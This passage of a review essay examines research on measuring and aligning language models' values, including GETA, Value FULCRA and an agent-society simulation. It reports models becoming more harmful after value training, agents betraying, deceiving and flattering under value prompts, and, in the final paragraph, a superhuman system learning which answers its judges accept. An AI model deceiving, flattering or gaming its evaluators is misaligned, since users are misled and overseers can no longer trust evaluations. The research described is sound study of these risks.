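where the sums run over AI models Mᵢ and tasks aⱼ. "Collapse" means that adopting the rule makes AI useless or brings disaster to society, and "violation" means that it goes against the will of most people. Both probabilities assume that the rule is in force under the two principles. A rule passes if π(c) is zero or, in practice, below a small number ε. Yi and Xie suggested estimating the first probability with simulated societies of AI agents, and the second with simulations or with testers who try to provoke bad behaviour.

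They gave no numbers, but an example with one model, one task and ε = 0.05 shows the effect of the multiplication. Suppose a rule requires AI systems to publish everyone's private messages. Society survives, so the probability of collapse is 0, while the probability of violation is 0.9. The product is 0, so the rule passes. A second rule makes AI systems approve every loan application. Most people welcome it, so the probability of violation is 0, and the rule passes even though the banks fail and the probability of collapse is 0.8. A third rule, with a probability of 0.3 for each danger, scores 0.09, which is above ε, so it fails, though it is arguably the least bad of the three.

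This isn't acceptable as a safety test, which should reject a rule if either outcome is likely. Yi and Xie assumed that the two outcomes are independent, so the product is the probability that both happen. The probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂), which gives 0.9 for the messages, 0.8 for the loans and 0.51 for the third rule. The requirement that most people agree would still block the rule about messages, but the scheme wouldn't stop a popular rule that ends in disaster. The sum also grows with the number of models and tasks, so a rule can fail merely because the examiner has counted more of them. An average would avoid this.

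The fault doesn't show in their own examples, where both outcomes go wrong together. They argued that if AI systems were free to lie, users couldn't check the answers and would stop trusting them. Even an honest system would spread falsehoods, because it might use or learn from other systems' output, and people would eventually abandon AI. They concluded that honesty should be a rule, and so should fairness, since everyone belongs to some group and could suffer discrimination. These arguments are reasonable but don't depend on the formula. Requiring rules to hold in all circumstances also brings back the conflict that Yi and Xie had criticised, since no system could obey absolute rules of both transparency and security.

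### Ten models answer a moral questionnaire

Yi and Xie also gave ten language models the questionnaire from moral foundations theory. They preferred this theory to Schwartz's because only some of Schwartz's values are about morality. The models had from 6 billion to several hundred billion weights. They included GPT-4, ChatGPT, Google's Bard, the Chinese models SparkDesk and ChatGLM, and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA, which had no alignment training. Yi and Xie asked each model every question three times and averaged the answers. When a closed model refused, they recorded a fairly neutral answer, and for an open model they took the option it gave the highest probability.

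The newer aligned models leaned towards care and fairness, and Bard and GPT-4 scored especially high. On loyalty, authority and sanctity, the aligned models scored even lower than unaligned LLaMA. Yi and Xie explained that developers had worked to reduce toxicity and bias, which correspond to care and fairness, while the other three concerns vary more between cultures. The effect of size was less clear. The larger LLaMA scored higher than the smaller one on four of the five concerns, but GLM-130B did poorly despite its 130 billion weights, perhaps because it tended to give the same answer to everything.

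They warned that the conclusions might not be robust, because the questionnaire is short and the models' answers vary at random. They treated higher scores as closer agreement with human morality and concluded that the models were not fully aligned, but their chart has no human scores to compare them with. The models' lean towards care and fairness resembles the pattern among American liberals, so a low score on authority may reflect a particular moral outlook rather than a lack of morality. The answers substituted for refusals could also have affected the profiles of the more cautious models.

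### Equilibrium alignment

The second half of the review proposes a framework that Yi and Xie called equilibrium alignment. They first defined what it means for a model to be aligned. For each input x, compare the model's answer y with a human answer y* on a set of values vᵢ. The model is aligned enough when

E[Σᵢ |P(vᵢ | y*) − P(vᵢ | y)|] < ε,

that is, when its answers express the values about as much as people's answers do. The target is human performance, since even people's answers rarely express every value perfectly. A model can therefore meet the definition while sharing the faults of the people who wrote the answers.

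The formula depends on a judge that can estimate P(v | y), the probability that a text respects a value. Yi and Xie wanted this judge to handle unfamiliar texts, apply values absent from its training, allow for different cultures and explain its decisions. They proposed testing whether the aligned model understands moral concepts, recognises moral problems, corrects its mistakes and still performs well on ordinary tasks. They also separated moral judgement from moral action, because a model may answer a moral question correctly and then violate the same principle when it writes an essay.

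For training, they borrowed the philosopher John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust general principles and judgements about particular cases until the two agree. In their version, a short list of universal principles constrains the model from above. From below, the model learns the values that people's reactions to its answers reveal:

v′ = argmaxᵥ E[P_human(v | x, y)]

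The learned values let it adapt to local customs, and the principles keep it from absorbing prejudices that many users share.

Yi and Xie proposed this as a research direction and didn't build a system to test it. In Rawls's method, a firm judgement about a case can overturn a principle, but Yi and Xie give the universal principles priority, much like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The review doesn't explain how experience could correct a bad principle.

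### The argument for intrinsic values

*From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, August 2023) surveyed the goals researchers were trying to align models with. Jing Yao was first author and Yi second. The paper starts from the premise that the choice of goal matters, because training a model towards the wrong one can backfire.

The next premise, which Yi repeated in the 2025 talk, is that following instructions and satisfying preferences are not enough. Yao and colleagues objected to relying on preferences because raters choose between answers without a stated standard, and their choices contain biases and contradictions. A model that learns from a limited number of these choices may miss the general pattern and so treat similar questions differently.

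They therefore inferred that the target should be values, meaning principles about what is good and what ought to be done for humanity as a whole. They expected this to make models more consistent. The argument, like the one in Yi's later talk, also depends on values carrying over to unfamiliar cases, and the survey has no experiment comparing training on values with training on preferences. Yao and colleagues also conceded that existing methods didn't yet train models on the principles directly. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model uses written principles to criticise and revise answers, but the final model still learns from the resulting examples. It could generalise wrongly from those examples, much as it could from raters' choices.

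The remaining question is which values to use. "Helpful, honest and harmless", the most common standard at the time, has no settled order of priority when its parts conflict, and small groups of researchers wrote many of the detailed rules. Collections of everyday norms are too specific to cover every case. Yao and colleagues therefore favoured Schwartz's theory and moral foundations theory, which social scientists had tested for decades. But those tests measured how well the theories describe people. Schwartz's list includes power and hedonism, with no guidance on how much weight a machine should give them. Yao and colleagues also noted that nobody had studied how Schwartz's values relate to the risks of large models.

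The most serious objection is that people's values conflict. Suppose a woman asks a model whether to turn down a job abroad to look after her parents. Someone who ranks self-direction first and someone who ranks tradition first will want different advice, and considering the welfare of humanity as a whole doesn't settle which advice to give. Models were not neutral in such disputes either. The survey cites a study that found their answers were closest to the opinions of people in the United States, Europe and South America.

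Yao and colleagues accepted that values differ between countries and change over time, and concluded that alignment methods must be able to adapt. Yao (2023) reaches the same conclusion in *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values*, a short summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. But adaptation weakens the case for aligning models with values rather than preferences. Consistency was one of the promised advantages, and a model that adapts to each community will answer the same question differently in each. Adaptation also leaves open who chooses the values. Fung's proposal to supply them from outside would take the choice away from AI researchers, but a government, a company and a user could each supply different values, and the survey offers no way to decide between them.

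## Measuring and shaping the values of language models, 2023 to 2026

The 2023 survey had left open whose values a model should follow. Value Compass took up that problem as part of a larger plan, which Microsoft divides into three questions: what values AI has, which values it should adopt, and how to align it with human values that differ between cultures and change over time. Much of the published work is on measurement, because the other two questions depend on it. To decide which values AI should adopt, the project looks for those that best reduce harm and increase user satisfaction. Satisfaction is close to the preference target that the survey had rejected, so the project brings preferences back as a way to choose between values.

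### Values as a diagnosis of risk

In the FAR.AI talk of April 2025, Yi also reported a "clear correlation" between models' known risks and their priorities among human values, as evidence that these hidden priorities can predict unsafe behaviour. Yi said that simply telling a model to value safety or benevolence reduces the risk, and introduced a public leaderboard that compares about 30 models in this way.

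Yi gave the example of OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which differ clearly on two of Schwartz's values, stimulation and self-direction. When asked whether traditional or experiential learning matters more, o3-mini answered experiential learning, because it develops soft skills such as creativity. R1 answered traditional learning, because exams are still traditional and a student who doesn't memorise and practise will lose out.

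The example makes it plausible that priorities affect advice, but R1's reason is a claim about exams, so a teacher who cares most about creativity might give the same advice to a student with an entrance exam next month. Neither answer is unsafe, so the safety claim rests on the correlation, for which Yi gave no figure in the talk. Released models differ in size, training data and safety work as well as values. A developer's safety work could produce both the approved values and the low risk, without one causing the other.

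### What a test of values can miss

Later work supports Yi's worry that a test may measure only what a model knows about values. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found that models giving advice stated socially desirable values and then didn't follow them in their responses. A single answer is also weak evidence of a model's values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) put about 150,000 queries to models and found that their answers vary when the same question is repeated, so a model's values look more like a distribution than a point. The advanced models' answers clustered around an idealised core, but a model that had only learned the approved answers would probably show the same pattern.

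Another problem is that a model's training data may include the test. In 2023 most tests of values were questionnaires written for people, and these were likely to appear in that data. *Denevil* (2023), with Shitong Duan as first author and Yi as a corresponding author, began the group's move away from fixed questions. Its program generates questions for a particular model and searches for those that lead the model to violate the values being tested.

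In *Raising the Bar*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2024) combined this idea with the statistics of human exams to create a test called GETA, short for generative evolving testing of values. Han Jiang, of Tongji University, did the work as an intern at Microsoft, and Yi was again a corresponding author. The researchers argued that fixed tests make newer models look better than they are, because the questions leak into training data and because models improve until nearly all of them pass. Successive GPT versions had done better and better on a standard toxicity test, but they still produced far more harmful text when tested on newer datasets.

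### How GETA works

Psychologists have long used adaptive exams, which give stronger candidates harder questions. GETA uses a standard formula from that field, item response theory, for the probability that model i gives an acceptable answer to question j:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−cⱼ(aᵢ − bⱼ)))

Here a is the model's "value conformity", b is the question's difficulty, and c is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the question separates better models from worse ones. A model whose conformity equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. If its conformity is 1 higher than the difficulty, the chance is 73% when c is 1 and 95% when c is 3.

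A question gives c²p(1 − p) units of information about a, which is greatest when p is 0.5. When c is 1, a question the model has an even chance of failing gives 0.25 units, while one it passes 95% of the time gives less than 0.05. The best next question therefore has a difficulty equal to the model's current score.

An ordinary adaptive exam picks each question from a fixed stock, which can leak or run out of hard questions. GETA writes new questions instead, using three networks. One estimates a model's conformity from its answers so far, and another estimates a question's difficulty and discrimination from how all the models answered it. The third, a version of the language model LLaMA-3-8B, writes questions of a requested difficulty. The three train together on an objective like that of the variational autoencoder, with conformity and difficulty as the latent variables. This gives an exact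 form to Yi's idea of values as a latent variable.

The test starts from a few seed questions and runs for ten rounds. In each round, the program generates 100 candidate questions for each model at that model's current level, and all the models answer them. The generator often misses the target difficulty, so the program works out the real difficulty from the answers and counts only the ten closest questions towards the score. It collects questions that miss by more than 0.5 to retrain the generator, which learns to write harder questions than any in its original data.

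Jiang and colleagues trained the system on 15,000 questions from 12 existing datasets, divided equally among social bias, ethics and toxicity, and tested eight models. They rescaled the scores so that the best of the eight gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The table gives five models' scores, first on the fixed questions and then on GETA.

| Model | Bias | Ethics | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.00 → 0.71 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.86 |
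| GPT-3.5 | 0.96 → 0.95 | 0.75 → 0.67 | 0.93 → 0.72 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 0.97 → 0.84 | 0.53 → 0.14 | 0.83 → 0.87 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.00 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.18 → 1.00 |
| Orca-2 13B | 0.33 → 0.00 | 0.52 → 0.45 | 0.34 → 0.50 |

The smaller LLaMA-2 moved from last place to first on bias. When Jiang and colleagues looked more closely, they found bias in 39.67% of its responses, compared with 80.91% for the larger LLaMA-2. They suggested that the larger model follows instructions too readily, so it picks one of two options even when both are biased.

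To check the rankings, Jiang and colleagues compared them with public safety leaderboards and with the models' behaviour on unseen questions, some similar to the training data and some quite different. The average correlation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.875 for GETA and 0.759 for an ordinary adaptive test. Most of the gain came from the estimation method. When they kept that method but took the questions from a fixed stock, the average was still 0.859, and on the questions quite different from the training data this version did better than the full system, with 0.834 against 0.793. New questions protect against leaks, but they added little accuracy for these eight models, all now old. About 150 questions are enough for a score, but generating 100 candidates for each of eight models over ten rounds means writing and answering 8,000 questions.

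Some of the sample questions also cast doubt on whether all of GETA measures values. One ethics question describes a boy who stays home from a dance after his mother leaves, and the model has to name the virtue or vice. This tests moral vocabulary, the kind of knowledge Yi wanted to go beyond. A difficult toxicity question asks how to reach websites that a country blocks. Gemini failed it and the larger LLaMA-2 passed, presumably by declining to help. Someone who ranks self-direction above conformity might reverse those marks.

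Most developers also want models to behave the same way on GETA's three topics. In *AdAEM*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied the values on which models differ. They argued that generic or outdated questions reveal only what models have in common, and their program keeps generating new questions that reveal the differences. The question about styles of learning in Yi's talk is of this type.

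### Schwartz's values as a target

A measurement can also serve as a training target. In *Value FULCRA* (2023), Jing Yao, Yi and three others built a dataset of 5,000 model outputs, each paired with a "value vector", a list of numbers rating the output on Schwartz's values. They then trained evaluators to produce these vectors for new outputs.

An invented example shows how a vector can guide training. An answer scores +1 on a value it promotes, −1 on a value it violates, and 0 otherwise. The forged poem scores +1 for power and −1 for benevolence. A refusal that offers a poem in the user's own name scores 0 for power and +1 for benevolence. If the target is also 0 and +1, the squared distance from it is 1² + 2² = 5 for the forgery and 0 for the refusal. A training program can reward the smaller distance. Another community could set a different target, perhaps from its responses to a values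 survey, without having people compare thousands of pairs of model answers.

This works only if the evaluator is reliable. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) had several language models rate 10,000 texts for each Schwartz value on a scale from −10 to 10. Ratings of the same text for the same value ranged from strongly negative to positive, and changed when the prompt was reworded. Asking the models to rank texts against each other gave more consistent results. A model trained towards an unstable rating would partly learn the evaluator's quirks, as a poetry model trained on rare words had learned to stray from the topic. In *CLAVE*, Yao, Yi and Xie (2024) tried to make evaluators more reliable by combining a large commercial model, which handles varied wording, with a small one that can learn a new definition of a value from few examples.

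Even with a perfect evaluator, researchers would still have to choose which values a model should have. A survey average describes what people in a country value, including how much they value power, and it can hide the views of a minority that disagrees.

### Do values predict safety?

The most direct test came from *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs* (2025), by Choi, Lee and colleagues, including Yi. They trained 154 copies of Llama-2 7B to reflect different mixtures of Schwartz's values. Fourteen had extreme profiles, with one value or one group of related values set to 6 and the rest to 1. The other 140 had the profiles of real respondents to the European Social Survey. They trained each model to write arguments that fit its profile and then to predict how far it would agree with statements about values.

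On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the original model had a 17.0% chance of producing some, and the value-trained models averaged 30.9%. A copy trained on general instructions had only a 4.9% chance, so further training doesn't always increase toxicity. The arguments used in training weren't an obvious cause, since only five of more than 8,000 samples had a toxicity score above 50%. Describing the values in a prompt, without training, left the chance almost unchanged at 17.7%.

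Choi and colleagues then related the strength of each value to particular harms, using GPT-4o to judge the models' answers. Models that put more weight on hedonism gave more harmful answers about sexual content and physical harm. Greater weight on power was associated with more hate speech but less deception, violence and invasion of privacy. Greater weight on universalism, or concern for all people and nature, was associated with more deception and unethical political campaigning.

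These findings support Yi's claim that values carry information about risk, but they make the claim harder to use, because nobody would guess from the values' names which ones are dangerous. Choi and colleagues used studies of human psychology to explain many of the links, but those explanations came after the results. They also noted that the arguments used to train models on power often called for preventing violence. Those models may have picked up opinions that happened to accompany the value, and different arguments could have produced a different link.

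They also changed the models' values directly. Since universalism had been associated with deception, they told models to disregard it and then asked them for help deceiving people. The table shows average harmfulness on a five-point scale.

| Model | No added prompt | Told to be safe | Told to disregard universalism | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, value-trained | 3.43 | 2.91 | 2.69 | 2.54 |
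| Llama-2, original | 3.51 | 3.34 | 3.39 | 3.09 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.59 | 3.39 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 4.20 | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.55 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 4.58 | 3.92 | 4.30 | 4.32 |

The instruction reduced harm in every model, especially those with trained values. This is better evidence of cause than a correlation among released models, because each model answered both with and without the instruction. But the comparison did not include a prompt to disregard an unrelated value, and any added instruction to hold back might make a model more cautious. For Gemma and Qwen, a plain request for safety worked better.

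*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior* (2026), an independent study, trained models on 15 values and found that positive ones made them safer. Every value also made the models more flattering and more inclined to talk like a person. Training on one value brought out others, sometimes opposed ones, so the values couldn't be adjusted independently.

### Values in a community of agents

People increasingly run language models as agents that deal with one another, and a value that is harmless in one model may have other effects in a group. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), with Yi as a corresponding author, simulated a community of 25 GPT-4o agents in *Human Values Matter*. Each agent uses about one unit of resources a day and drops out when it has none left. Agents earn resources by working in three factories, and can also explore, send messages, give gifts or attack. A factory with n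 workers runs at an efficiency of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3(n − 6))), the same S-shaped curve as in GETA, and divides its output equally among its workers.

Zhang and colleagues used prompts to strengthen or remove one value at a time and tracked the population of agents. Removing benevolence or security soon led to collapse. Strengthening power or stimulation kept the population low, and removing tradition caused a brief boom before the population settled. The outcome changed abruptly once about a quarter of the agents lacked benevolence.

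They also estimated how far the population could fall from its stable level and still recover. This margin was 19.0 agents with no value prompt, 5.4 without benevolence, 11.2 without power and 21.4 without tradition. The community therefore became more fragile even without power, a value that had held the population down.

GPT-5 counted types of behaviour in the logs. The power prompt correlated with betrayal and deception (0.87 for each), but also with cooperation (0.67). Benevolence correlated with sycophancy (0.79), which is consistent with the independent finding about flattery.

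The experimenters set the values and held the rest of the world constant, so the prompts caused the differences in population, but the link from betrayal or deception to collapse is only a correlation. The world was also harsh by design. Its factories can produce at most 25 units a day in total and never reach full efficiency, so the 25 starting agents can't all live on what they make. Benevolence might matter less where there is enough for everyone, and Zhang and colleagues limited their conclusions to communities under stress. They also noted that the judge may share the agents' biases. A check with a Mistral model gave similar patterns, but they warned against treating the tipping points as universal.

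Both experiments show that a model behaves differently after someone trains or tells it to hold a value. They do not test Yi's claim in the talk that the values measured in a model that nobody has altered in this way predict what it will do in a new kind of danger. To test that, researchers would have to measure the values of many released models, use them to predict the models' failures, and check whether those predictions are more accurate than predictions from an ordinary safety test.

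### A criticism of the field

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, questioned whether alignment research is about values. They read 94 papers and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences in place of values. Only a few described values as part of life in an actual society, and 91% didn't identify the people whose values a model should follow.

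The percentages are less reliable than they appear. Smart and colleagues collected work citing four well-known papers, most of which are about learning from human feedback, so the sample was likely to lean towards preferences. Pairs of readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines values, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was only 0.22. Still, Jing Yao, Yi and others made much the same complaint about preferences in their 2023 survey.

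Yi's research is the best reply to these criticisms. It answers the charge of leaving values undefined, but only part of the rest. *Value FULCRA* takes its definition of values from an established theory, names the dimensions, and separates them from users' choices between answers. The agent study treats values as affecting a whole community. But a value vector is still a short list of numbers, with little of the history and social setting that Smart and colleagues want, and whoever sets the target still decides whose values count.

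Smart and colleagues also argued that papers aimed at superintelligence postpone these questions. One of their examples, "Kim et al. 2024", is probably a survey that Yi wrote with HyunJin Kim and others on aligning AI systems more capable than people.

### Competence and conformity together

Superalignment means making an AI that surpasses humans conform to human values. In *Research on Superalignment Should Advance Now*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025) argued that researchers should start working on it before such an AI exists. They also argued that researchers should improve competence (how well the AI does its tasks) and conformity (how well it keeps to human values) in parallel, alternating between the two.

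Alternating between improving competence and improving conformity to values, in small steps, lets people check a system's values while they still understand most of what it does. If developers raise competence first, they may end up with a system whose work people can no longer judge, and most alignment training depends on human judgement. If they perfect conformity in a weak model first, they have no assurance that it will hold when the model becomes more capable.

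Kim and colleagues gave the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, as one example of a task that people couldn't supervise. Mathematics is relatively easy to supervise, however, because people and software can check each step of a proof, even if nobody could have found it unaided. A plan for a city's hospitals has no such check, because people could follow every step and still disagree about whether it treats patients fairly, or fail to notice that it serves some other aim.

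Alternating also requires a measure of conformity that stays accurate as the system improves. GETA is an early attempt, since its questions get harder as models improve. But a fairly small language model generated its questions, and its scores depend on people or other models recognising a bad answer. A system that surpasses these judges could learn which answers they accept.
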